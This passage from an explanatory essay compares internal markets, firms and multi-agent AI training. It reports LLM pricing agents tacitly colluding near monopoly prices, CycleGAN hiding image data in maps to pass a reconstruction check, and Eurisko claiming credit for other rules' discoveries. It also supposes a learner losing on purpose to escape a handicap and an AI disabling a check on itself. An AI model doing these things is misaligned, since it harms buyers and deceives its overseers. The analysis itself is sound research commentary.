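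A small difference in wording had a large effect. When the instructions repeated that profit was the goal, profits came close to the monopoly level. When they mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, the average price was 1.69, still well above the competitive price of 1.47. Telling the model to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken any threat of future punishment, made almost no difference.

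The models' notes sometimes included warnings against price wars. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound runs to an earlier period, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The warnings therefore contribute to the high prices, but this test suggests that they explain only a small part of them.

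The effect has not disappeared with newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-only instructions with GPT-5.2 and found average prices and profits about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, compared cheap models from four companies in a market with four firms, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In these runs, one model controlled all four firms:

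| Model | Δ | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 |

GPT-5 nano's score is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left, not because it competed. Gemini's average is also above the monopoly price, because in 4 of its 20 runs all the firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00.

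Lee found little sign of punishment once prices had settled. After the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini cut their prices only about one time in five when newly undercut. They had mostly stopped adjusting, which looks more like the critics' account of Q-learning than a cartel enforcing its price.

The firms in Lee's first set of markets all used the same model. Mixing models restored competition only sometimes. A market with one firm per model had a Δ of 0.02, but one with two Gemini firms and two Claude firms reached 0.92, higher than markets using either model alone. Averaged over all the combinations, mixed markets scored 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could be chance. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that variety helped more, with high prices weakening when the sellers differed.

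The evidence on instructions against collusion is also mixed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a simple request to avoid collusion drove prices below the competitive level, almost down to cost. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), a warning lowered prices for DeepSeek-V3.1 but left them above the competitive level. Changing the market worked better. Subtracting expected legal damages from the sellers' payoffs brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding an active entrant had the strongest effect.

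### A photograph hidden in a map

Collusion can also defeat a check that one network is supposed to provide on another. CycleGAN, an image-translation system from 2017, learns to convert pictures between two types, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matching pairs. One network, *F*, turns photographs into maps, and another, *G*, turns maps into photographs. As in an ordinary GAN, discriminators push both networks to produce realistic images.

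Looking real is not enough, because *F* could turn a photograph of one town into a convincing map of another. The designers therefore added a reconstruction check. *G* converts the map back into a photograph, and training reduces the average difference from the original:

E‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖

If *G* can recover the photograph, the map presumably describes the right place. But a street map leaves out most of a photograph's detail, such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so *G* should not be able to reconstruct the photograph closely from an ordinary map.

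Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) that the reconstructions contained details invisible in the maps. *F* had encoded them as faint, fine-grained patterns, and *G* had learned to decode them. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels can store 196,608 bits this way, or about 24 kilobytes, even if each colour value changes by at most one step out of 255. That is enough for a compressed photograph of the same size.

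The map still passed the discriminator's test and the reconstruction was accurate, but an accurate reconstruction no longer showed that the visible map was faithful. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes in its summary of the finding that the reconstruction check also makes CycleGAN especially vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an input produce large changes in the output.

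Training adjusted both *F* and *G* to reduce the same error, and a hidden code was an effective way to reduce it. The two never competed with each other, and the code did not require anything like an intention to deceive in either.

### What invites collusion

Collusion depends most on whether learners can gain together. A two-player zero-sum reward rules this out, but with three or more players, some can gain at the expense of others even if all the rewards add up to zero. A designer can also create shared gains by accident, for example by rewarding both a proposer and a solver more when they agree.

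Repetition lets a learner respond later to what a rival does now, which makes threats possible. Designers can prevent retaliation by clearing the learners' memory between rounds or changing their opponents. But this would not lower high prices that come from poor exploration, since Hansen, Misra and Pai found such prices in algorithms that could not retaliate.

A channel is anything one learner can change and another can observe. The sellers used prices as a channel, and CycleGAN used faint patterns. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models used direct communication to collude. But a wider channel doesn't always lead to more collusion. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without training for longer, Δ fell from 0.64 to 0.23, because the sellers had too little experience of each combination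 of prices to coordinate well.

Learners coordinate much more easily when they share a training signal. Each seller learned only from its own profit and had to find high prices by trial and error, but in CycleGAN the gradient of the reconstruction error passes back through *G* into *F*, so every training step changes the map in the direction that helps *G* most. A designer could prevent the two networks from developing a code together by training *G* separately on real maps and then freezing it. *F* might still find faint patterns that happen to improve *G*'s output, much as solvers in debate experiments learned to exploit a fixed judge.

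## Markets built inside a single learner

The sellers in the pricing experiments competed for outside customers. In the systems below, small programs inside one learner trade with each other, and the learner improves because the profitable programs survive. These systems are the most literal internal markets in machine learning because they have prices, property and bankruptcy.

The payments help with credit assignment, which is the problem of working out which actions helped when a learner takes a hundred actions and then receives one reward. In a market, the part of the learner that acts at each step pays the part that acted before it for the position it takes over, so the value of the reward passes back to the actions that made it possible. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed more generally that trade and prices could organise computing in large systems.

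### The bucket brigade and Eurisko

John Holland's bucket brigade, from 1985, was probably the first learner of this kind, according to Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. It consists of many simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a number called its strength, which works as its money:

1. Every rule whose condition matches the current situation makes a bid based on its strength.
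2. The highest bidders act, either by posting a message that other rules can respond to or by doing something in the outside world, such as moving a robot.
3. They pay their bids to the rules that acted one step earlier and set up the situation.
4. If the result is useful, an outside critic adds strength to the rules active at that moment.
5. New rules replace those that have gone bankrupt.

A rule that never earns a reward directly can still profit by setting up one that does. But Baum and Durdanovic (2000) point out in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that, in practice, these systems rarely kept stable chains of more than a few rules. They blame the lack of clear ownership. Several rules are active at once and share the reward, so a rule can make money just by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action did harm.

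Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb, had a similar weakness, though it did not use payments. One rule gained a high rating by recording itself as the source of discoveries that other rules had made. Baum and Durdanovic list Eurisko among the systems that do not enforce property rights.

### The Hayek machine

Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, describes a market designed to give every trader a reason to improve the whole system's results. He called it the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together knowledge scattered among many people. The traders, or agents, are short computer programs. One agent at a time owns the whole task in its current state, and only the owner may act on it. In the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested, each round works like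 this:

1. Every agent tries out its program on a copy of the current state and estimates what the resulting state would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the current owner and takes over the task.
3. The new owner carries out its actions and keeps any reward that follows.
4. It then sells the task in the next auction.

Suppose three agents finish a task in turn, bidding 4, 6 and 8, and the final reward is 10.

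| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, to the system | 6, from B | 2 |
| B | 6, to A | 8, from C | 2 |
| C | 8, to B | 10, the reward | 2 |

Only C receives the reward, but A and B earn as much as C. A's payment goes to the system because nobody owned the task before, so the three profits add up to the reward minus 4.

If a newcomer can do C's job and bids 9, it makes a profit of 1, and B's profit rises to 3. More competition pushes the price of each state up towards the reward it will eventually bring. Another newcomer might outbid B with 7 but leave the task in a state that nobody will pay more than 5 for. It would lose 2 each time and eventually go broke. Once prices match what each state is worth, a newcomer can make money only by getting more reward out of the task.

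Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting money and typically take a tenth of their profits. The system removes any agent whose money falls below its starting amount.

### What happens when money leaks or appears from nowhere

The market depends on agents receiving the full amount that others pay them. If half of every payment between agents disappeared, A would pay 4 and receive 3, and B would pay 6 and receive 4. Both would go broke, even though C needs them to earn its reward. Baum and Durdanovic charged their agents a tiny tax for computing time and found that the economy collapsed into essentially random agents when the tax was too high.

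Creating money causes a different kind of damage. If the system gave every owner a bonus of 1 out of nothing, two agents could sell the task back and forth at the same price, each undoing the other's move, and get richer without solving anything. Baum and Durdanovic saw cooperation disappear when they gave new agents money from outside, and more than once when a bug in their code created money by accident. Somers (2010), in *Compuchemical Economies*, quotes Baum's later warning that "an evolutionary program will always discover any loophole to earn money more simply". Williamson worried about owners who doctor the accounts, but in this market an accidental error was enough to end cooperation.

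Property rights were just as important. In the normal auction, an owner can refuse a low offer by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself. Baum and Durdanovic also tried choosing the winner at random, with each bidder's chance proportional to its bid, as some earlier researchers had recommended. If the bids are 8 and 2, the lower bidder wins one time in five, and the owner has to sell something worth 8 for only 2. With this change alone, the system never solved block-stacking problems with more than six blocks.

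### Stacking blocks

Block stacking was the main test. One stack of coloured blocks serves as a template, and three other stacks contain the same colours in a random arrangement. The learner has to copy the template onto one of the three, moving only the top block of a stack in each move, and then declare that it has finished. It gets a reward only if the copy is exact.

Baum and Durdanovic ran some tests with a hand-written function that counts how many blocks are correct, starting from the bottom. The neural networks in their comparison had an easier version of the task, in which the experimenters signaled when it was complete.

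| Learner | Given the count of correct blocks? | Height of stack solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek machine | Yes | 100 almost always, 200 almost 90% of the time in the best run |
| Hayek machine | No | About 50 |
| Neural network | Yes | 8 |
| Neural network | No | 4 |

The famous 200-block result depends on the designer supplying a good measure of progress, since the agents' bids were roughly proportional to that count. With an extra instruction that picks between two options at random, the system consistently discovered the exact count for itself. It then ran perhaps 100 times more slowly and, after a week, reliably solved only 20 blocks, which is still well beyond the other methods.

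The market also developed a division of labour that nobody had programmed. A few agents removed wrong blocks from the copy, about a thousand added blocks to it, and others declared the task finished. Hundreds of agents had to act in sequence to solve a tall stack, and the reward came only at the end.

The same approach stalled on harder puzzles. On Rubik's cube, the system got about halfway and stopped improving, because each further step needed a longer piece of code that had to appear all at once. Baum and Durdanovic then let some agents specialise in designing others. These agents learned useful tricks, but running them took so much computing time that the system did no better overall.

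Other researchers had trouble repeating the success. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of the machine, which had reportedly found five rules that solve stacks of any height. Their system reached height 30 within 1,000 attempts when they put in those five rules by hand, but it typically got stuck at height 5 when it had to find its own. This wasn't an exact replication, because they had changed some details, such as using a fixed reward, but they also found the system hard to keep stable.

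Kwee and colleagues had more success with an extension that gave the agents one bit of shared memory, which any owner could read or change. They tested it in a small maze where two squares look identical, but the right move is east from one and west from the other. After about 1,000 attempts, the agents had learned to set the bit before reaching those squares. The population had at times exceeded 1,000 agents, but only eight remained, and all of them bid 100, the full reward.

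### An auction with a proof

These experiments did not establish that agents seeking their own profit would make the best decisions for the whole system. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved a result of this kind for a different auction, in which each agent has one fixed action and learns only how much to bid in each state.

They used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If winning is worth 8 to an agent and the best rival bid is 6, any bid above 6 wins at a price of 6. Bidding less than 8 wouldn't lower that price, but it could lose the auction. Bidding more than 8 changes the result only when the best rival bid is also above 8, and then the agent pays more than winning is worth. An agent therefore does best by bidding what winning is worth to it, whatever the others do.

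In a chain of auctions, the winner's profit is

*r* + γ*b*′ − *p*

where *r* is any immediate reward, *b*′ is the highest bid in the next auction, *p* is the second-highest bid in this one, and γ sets how much a later payment counts. This creates money. If the two highest bids are 8 and 6, the buyer pays 6 but the seller receives 8. An agent could bid 100 and still pay 6, which would make the previous step look far more valuable than it is. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

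They prevent it by giving every agent a clone with the same action. Winning is worth the same to both, so if they bid truthfully, the two highest bids are equal and the payments balance. By the theorem, it is a Nash equilibrium in this market for every agent to bid the total future reward that the system can expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. The highest bidder is then always the best agent to act, so the system behaves optimally.

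The theorem does not guarantee that learning will find this equilibrium, and worse ones can exist. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The less suitable agent wins for free, and the better one would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2, so neither gains by changing its bid. Clones help here too, because each agent then has a rival that values winning equally.

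Chang and colleagues tested several versions on small tasks. One task was a line of six positions with a reward at the far end. Markets without clones did not find the best route. Adding clones was not enough, because bids varied at random and two clones seldom bid exactly the same. When the seller received the highest bid and the buyer paid the second-highest, bubbles still formed, and the agent for moving away from the goal outbid the agent for moving towards it. The version that learned fastest had clones, and the seller always received exactly what the buyer paid. In another task, a market choosing among ready-made skills adapted to a new goal faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills.

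### Why gradient descent won

In the Hayek machine, profits show which agents are useful but not how to improve an unprofitable one, so the system has to try random changes and see which make money. A gradient shows which way to adjust every parameter at once. Testing a million parameters one at a time takes a million trials, while backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, finds all million slopes with about as much computation as running the network a few times.

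Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, want to revive internal markets but accept that blindly trying out agents is comparatively inefficient. They add that a market must store many more agents than it ends up using.

Backpropagation and the bucket brigade pass value backwards in a similar way. Suppose an extra kilo of flour lets a baker make two more loaves, and each loaf sells for 3. The flour is worth 6 to the baker. If a miller gets half a kilo of flour from an extra kilo of grain, the grain is worth 3. The price of each input is the price of its output multiplied by a slope, which is the extra output from one more unit of input. Backpropagation calculates gradients the same way, so it does much of what the bucket brigade was designed to do without waiting for sales to happen.

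The argument for reviving these markets is that they are flexible. The number of steps in a market can depend on the problem, whereas an ordinary network does a fixed amount of calculation. In principle, a trader could also profit by improving any part of the learner, including its training settings, though Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say this needs a formal proof. They propose splitting the task into separate goods, so that agents can specialise and work in parallel instead of bidding for the whole task. But prices that balance supply and demand for many goods at once are often too hard to compute.

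They prove that a market can reproduce the calculations of a standard type of neural network. The proof gives money only to agents that already match the network's parameters, so it doesn't show that trading would find those agents. The paper is a proposal without experiments. Its suggestions include letting agents learn by backpropagation within a market, much as the bidders in Chang and colleagues' experiments learned from gradients, and using language models as the agents.

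### Language models as traders

A language model can read a description of a failure and suggest a sensible correction, so the changes no longer have to be random. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market on this idea in *Economy of Minds*. All the agents use the same language model, whose parameters never change, and differ only in their instructions. Agents with money produce variations of themselves, and bankrupt ones propose corrected replacements. When a new agent first becomes eligible to act, its bid is set slightly above its rivals' so that it gets at least one trial.

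On mathematics problems, agents limited to short answers and narrow roles scored 15.9 per cent before training. After training, the best run scored 57.0 per cent, but the average was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent reported for the same model working alone without those limits. On a chip-design task, the market did better than a single agent, with an average score of 39.3 compared with 43.1 (lower is better). Changing the rent or the rewards lowered the average on the mathematics problems to between 39.0 and 41.8 per cent, so the designer still has to set the economy's rules with some care.

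Bids in that market do not depend on agents knowing their own abilities. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether language models have that knowledge by asking six models to predict their chance of fixing each of 93 software bugs and how many tokens (the units of text that companies charge for) the attempt would use.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens |
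|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

Only the two Claude models predicted their successes better than a forecast that gave every task the average chance of success. This evaluation is slightly harsh, because the question left out that the models could run tests and revise their work.

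Errors like these distort an auction. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the lowest price at which each model should accept a job, given a $2 penalty for failure:

(cost + 2(1 − *p*)) / *p*

where *p* is the model's predicted chance of success. If a job costs $0.10, a model that predicts 0.9 asks for $0.33, while one that predicts 0.6 asks for $1.50. The buyer's maximum price varied at random between $0 and $1, so the cautious model would never get the job. GPT-5.2 won only 5.4 per cent of its auctions and earned $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 if it had known which tasks it could do. Overconfident Gemini won 84.6 per cent.

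In a live test on 50 tasks, a market of six bidding models solved 29 and GPT-5.2 alone solved 24, a difference that could be due to chance. Fradkin and Krishnan then replaced the bidding with a central model that assigned each task. This setup solved 27, while a second run of the market solved 23. They concluded that the market's advantage probably came from having different models available, including for a second attempt, and not from the bidding.

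In the 2026 Strange Loop Canon essay *Why Coase needs Hayek*, Krishnan drew a more favourable conclusion from a smaller experiment. The experiment used 15 hand-written tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis.

| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three models bid for each task | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One strong model works alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| One model manages three others | 6.7 | $5.33 |

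The manager cost four times as much as the market and did slightly worse. But with only 15 tasks, a single problem can make a large difference. In reasoning, the market scored 7.1 and the lone model 5.1, largely because only the market answered one probability question correctly. In coding, 4 of the market's 15 runs never found a worker.

The two systems in the experiment also differed in more than whether they used prices or a manager. The market could pass a failed task to another model, and the essay credits these retries for much of the market's success. The manager had to split each task, combine the pieces, criticise the result and revise it. The central model in *MarketBench* only had to choose a worker, and it did at least as well as the market, so the manager's extra cost and lower score may come from dividing up the work rather than from central control.

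The three bidders in the experiment described in Strange Loop Canon included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus, but the post does not name the third. The six bidders in *MarketBench* came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both experiments are therefore closer to a buyer choosing among independent suppliers than to a market inside a single learner. The differences between the models seem to have helped most, and those differences came from separate training by different companies.

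## Where the comparison between a firm and a training run holds and where it fails

The economists' puzzle is about an owner who wants the benefits of a market without giving up control. A buyer who chooses among models from several companies doesn't face this puzzle, because that is an ordinary market. At least one company has deliberately tried to combine market benefits with control, and its experience helps show which of the owner's difficulties also arise in a training run and which depend on people taking part.

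### Oticon's internal market

*Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss, 2001) describes what happened after the Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon abolished its departments in 1991 and let employees choose their own projects. Oticon's market share had fallen from 15 per cent in 1979 to 7 per cent in 1987. Its new chief executive, Lars Kolind, wanted to develop products faster and make better use of what employees already knew. He called his design the "spaghetti organisation".

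Anyone at Oticon could propose a project, advertise it on an electronic noticeboard and recruit colleagues, who could join as many projects as they liked. Project leaders negotiated salaries, pay depended more on performance, and over half the employees bought shares in the company. But Oticon did not use internal prices, and a committee of Kolind and three other managers had to approve every project. A project had to fit the company's business and show a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30 per cent. A project costing 1 million kroner would have needed to bring in about 2.2 million if all its income came at the end of the third year.

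At first, the results were excellent. Oticon halved its development time and launched 15 new products within about two years, after launching none in the last years of the old structure. Revenue rose from 477 million kroner in 1991 to 940 million in 1995.

But the committee could still stop a project or move its staff, and often did. It published no general plans, because it expected them to go out of date. At a 1995 meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!", employees complained that managers interrupted projects for no clear reason and that the company was better at starting projects than finishing them. From 1996, Oticon gradually moved to a more conventional structure in which managers propose most projects and appoint their leaders. They now examine each project more carefully before approving it and rarely stop it afterwards.

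Foss thinks the interventions were most likely the main cause of the change, but there were other problems. People could leave a project whenever a better one came along, and nobody kept track of their hours. About 70 projects ran at once, but the company kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest. Foss thinks better project management could have fixed these problems without a reorganisation. That is plausible but hard to establish from one company, especially since he relied mainly on earlier written accounts and interviewed only Kolind and the personnel manager.

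*Untangling spaghetti*, a teaching case from the business school IMD, gives a different explanation. In its account, the bottom-up approach raised sales for almost two decades but became too fragmented and costly as the company grew, and managers redesigned it after an expensive product failed and a new president took over.

The experiment was only partly a failure. Revenue kept growing after the retreat, reaching 1,884 million kroner in 1999, but most of the later products were offshoots of a digital hearing aid from 1996. Foss suggests that a few years of the spaghetti organization may have been worthwhile even if Kolind had known it could not last.

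### Is selective intervention impossible?

Williamson thought a manager could not credibly promise to intervene only for good reasons, because no court will enforce such a promise. Foss objects that if promises to delegate were worthless, companies would rarely delegate, but they do it all the time. A manager who breaks such a promise loses the trust of people he has to keep working with, which may be reason enough to keep it.

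Baker and colleagues make this precise with a model in which a firm promises bonuses that no court could enforce. The promise can hold only if

largest bonus − smallest bonus ≤ (*S*_firm − *S*_fallback) / *r*

where *S*_firm is the total value the arrangement creates in each period and *r* is the interest rate per period. *S*_fallback is what the two sides would create after a broken promise, when they deal with each other either as separate firms or as employer and employee, whichever is worth more, but without informal promises.

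If bonuses range from 0 to 10 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, a promise to pay them is believable only if the arrangement creates at least 0.5 more per period than the fallback. A firm that copies the market exactly creates no more than the market would, so it can't meet this requirement and the promise fails. But a firm that improves on the market's incentives may create enough extra value to make its promises believable. Baker and colleagues conclude that selective intervention "can sometimes work", although telling an acquired unit to carry on exactly as before does not. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) uses a related model to show that a merger also changes how tempted each side is to break an informal promise.

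Markets have trouble enforcing promises too. In his 2006 post, Foss points out that Williamson's comparison assumes that courts mostly work well. Where courts work badly, a firm may keep its promises better than a market does.

Owners can also make it harder for themselves to meddle. Foss, Foss and Vázquez (2006), in *'Tying the manager's hands'*, suggest that it helps if managers stake their reputations, employees control important assets or trade unions are strong. Extra layers of management may also help, because a chief executive who knows little about a project has less reason to interfere with it. If so, Oticon's flat structure made its problem worse. Google tried restraint in 2010, when it let some units run like start-ups with almost no approvals from headquarters. Klein notes that insiders doubted this would work.

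Foss now has a more favourable view of intervention. In Notes from Strategy Scholar's *More on Selective Intervention*, he describes a study with three colleagues of 528 units in a European financial services company. Units whose staff reported frequent intervention by headquarters carried out its strategy better. They argue that people know what to expect when intervention is frequent and visible, but are left guessing when it is occasional. This conflicts with the Oticon study less than it might seem to, because the new study measured how well units followed a strategy set by headquarters, which is where intervention should help most. Oticon wanted its employees to come up with things that headquarters had not thought of.

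### What binds a designer

The designer of a training run can write the rules into a program that has no incentive to depart from them. For 44 days, the AlphaStar league reset its exploiters according to conditions set in advance. A program can also test a learner on schedule, such as every thousand steps, without needing a reason to do so. Owners of firms find it difficult to keep to a schedule of inspections. Crémer describes a model by Fahad Khalil in which an owner has the right to audit but cannot commit to how often he will do it, so the contract has to give him a reason to audit as well as give the worker a reason to behave.

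But code binds the learners more than the designer, who can stop the program, edit it and restart from an earlier copy. Crémer credits Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart with the idea that a contract sets up a game in which the owner is also a player. This describes a training run well, because the designer watches the results and decides what to do next, as Oticon's committee did.

At Oticon, the harm came mostly from what employees expected after several interventions. In an ordinary training run, by contrast, an intervention changes the contest from then on but doesn't affect how the learners train beforehand.

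### Whether learners hold back

A later loss that never enters a learner's rewards, like the resets in the AlphaStar league, has no effect on its training. The central mechanism in Williamson's explanation may therefore be missing. Foss adds that even people on a fixed wage lose motivation when managers overrule them arbitrarily, but the learners show no sign of this either.

A successful training run is limited evidence about firms, because the designer may have made repairs that would have led a firm's employees to stop trusting it. Failures are more informative. If a contest goes wrong even though no learner held back, the same problem could arise in a firm whose managers trust the owner completely. The blind spot that self-play left in Go programs is a failure of this kind.

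Learners don't hold back in these contests partly because they are rewarded for each game separately. Suppose a win earns 1 point, but the designer then handicaps the winner for five games, cutting its average from 0.7 to 0.4 points per game. Winning the first game brings 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3 points over the six games, while losing it on purpose brings 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. A learner trained on each game separately would still try to win the first game, but one trained on the six-game total could learn to lose it. The simulated sellers already learned from future profits, so this wouldn't require an unusual training method.

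If a language model could work out from a description of the training what would happen to winners, it might hold back without first experiencing the loss. The experiments with problem-setting models and debaters did not test for this.

Common ownership creates another problem in both settings. Economists use the term *influence activities* for the effort people spend on swaying a decision-maker instead of doing their jobs. Crémer explains that managers can't just ignore this lobbying, because the people doing it may also have information worth acting on. Oticon's project groups lobbied the committee for high priority because high-priority projects attracted staff more easily. In the debate experiments, the solvers that imitated their judge's comments did something similar, although nobody had to intend it. Go players can't lobby because the rules settle the result. The problem comes from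 having a judge whose decisions the contestants can influence, and it can occur even when the contestants aren't human.

### What rivals know and who can join

Markets leave decisions to the people with local knowledge. Hayek thought this knowledge was often too short-lived or too hard to put into words to pass on to a central office. Oticon's internal market worked partly because it left decisions to such people. Employees had started developing in-the-ear hearing aids in 1979, but managers expected the aids to fail. The internal market let employees revive the work, which contributed to many of the company's products in the 1990s.

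Copies of one model start with no private knowledge, though a designer can make them learn in different ways. A training run is clearly better than a firm at spreading discoveries, because the designer can copy the learner that made them. At Oticon, by contrast, some project teams kept knowledge from each other because they were competing for resources.

A training run is worse than a market of independent owners at producing differences that the run's owner would not have chosen. AlphaStar's exploiters had different jobs, but DeepMind chose those jobs. Independent owners have their own information and aims, and can act on an idea that everyone in an established firm thinks is foolish. When the American company Starkey brought out a hearing aid in 1987 that was much more sophisticated than anything Oticon sold, it didn't need Oticon's permission.

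At Oticon, any employee could propose a project, but only one committee could approve it. In an open market, someone with a rejected idea can look for another backer. A training run is more closed than either, because a learner can join only if the designer adds it.

Designers can open the contest to outsiders by publishing the trained program. KataGo's developer did this, and outsiders found a weakness that self-play had missed. Publishing brings some of the benefit of free entry, but only after training, and the designer still decides whether to include the new opponent in the next round.

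### Selection from outside

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, gives another reason why firms may need a market around them. In its example, the only feedback a business gets is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions and gets one bit of information about all of them together. If the business fails, nobody can tell which decision was to blame. Across many businesses, good decisions should be more common among the survivors, but learning this way is slow and destroys a lot of companies.

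Firms therefore use faster measures, such as the number of daily users. These show within days whether a change seems to have helped, but a firm can improve them while losing money. Gwern argues that a firm needs both fast internal learning, which produces most of the improvement, and slow selection from outside, which eventually removes firms whose internal measures were misleading. For animals, evolution provides the slow selection, since their brains learn quickly but can learn the wrong things.

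The slow method uses experience inefficiently on its own. In the essay's comparison, an evolutionary method for Atari games needed 3 to 10 times as much experience as gradient methods. On a simple pole-balancing task, standard gradient methods could struggle to succeed in 10,000 attempts, while a method that also learned to predict the effects of its actions could succeed in about ten.

Selection also improves a population only if the survivors can reproduce. Companies vary and go bankrupt, but they cannot copy themselves. A new division may have none of its parent's strengths, which may be why the best-run companies do not take over every industry. A training run can copy its learners exactly, so outside selection should work better on them than on firms. Gwern's main example from machine learning is a population of agents that learned to play capture the flag.

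The argument fits less well where the fast signal is already accurate. AlphaZero did well without the test that AlphaGo Zero used to select each new network, because every gradient step already used the true result of a game. Similarly, the Python filter that kept problem-setting models from collapsing checked each question immediately. These systems needed a source of truth that the learners could not change, but it did not have to be slow or eliminate the losers.

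An accurate outside signal can still fail to reveal a weakness, as happened with KataGo. Bankruptcy has the same limitation. It reveals only the weaknesses exposed by events that actually occur, so a bank that would fail in a crisis may look well run until one happens.

Selection also promotes only what it measures, so selecting for profit would keep the simulated sellers that held their prices high. Bankruptcy isn't always fair either, since companies also fail through bad luck or survive through government help. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that selection works less well when failure depends less on what customers want.

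### Which experiments people hear about

Teams rarely publish failed training runs. If 20 teams try a design that works one time in ten, two should succeed on average, and anyone who sees only those two will think the design is reliable. Some teams do report failures, as Tencent's researchers did with their first copies of the AlphaStar league, but failures are easier to publish alongside a working version.

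Business research has the same bias. Foss cites a report that by 1999 Oticon had become IMD's best-selling case study ever. According to a 1994 account of the company, there could be "no turning back". Two academic studies from 2000 presented the spaghetti organisation as a lasting success without mentioning that the company had largely given it up.

Foss could correct the record on Oticon years later because the company had left annual reports, press coverage and people to interview. A failed training run may leave nothing that outsiders can examine. But other teams can repeat a published run if they have the code and the money, whereas nobody can run Oticon again without the committee's interventions. Some of the most useful evidence on leagues and on markets inside learners came from teams that had trouble rebuilding them.

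### One owner or one agent

A designer's success in running a productive contest does not show that a single agent could be both the manager and all the contestants. In Absolute Zero and the debate experiments, one model played both sides, but it was not the manager. People wrote the program that assigned rewards and decided when to stop, and the model could not change it.

R-Zero came closer because the solver did part of the manager's job when it determined which answers counted as correct, but people still wrote the rules.

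A single agent would avoid the risk of an owner taking the profits of its parts, because the parts have no separate income unless someone gives them one, as in the Hayek machine. But the remedies for meddling would be harder to use. A chief executive can stay ignorant of a project's details, while an agent would need a barrier between the part that manages and the parts that compete, and with a strong enough barrier it would begin to resemble several agents.

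It would also need a check that it could not turn off. Gwern's essay treats pain as such a check, one that a person always has and cannot easily overrule. People born unable to feel pain injure themselves badly, even when they are intelligent and know the danger. Researchers once built gloves and socks to warn patients who had lost the ability to feel pain, but the patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

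An AI that could edit the rules of its own internal contest would be in much the same position as those patients. It could suspend a check whenever that brought an immediate benefit, even if it had set up the check for good reasons. A designer could prevent this by building in a check that the AI cannot alter, much as evolution built in pain. But the contest would then still depend on an outside manager for that check, which is its most important part.
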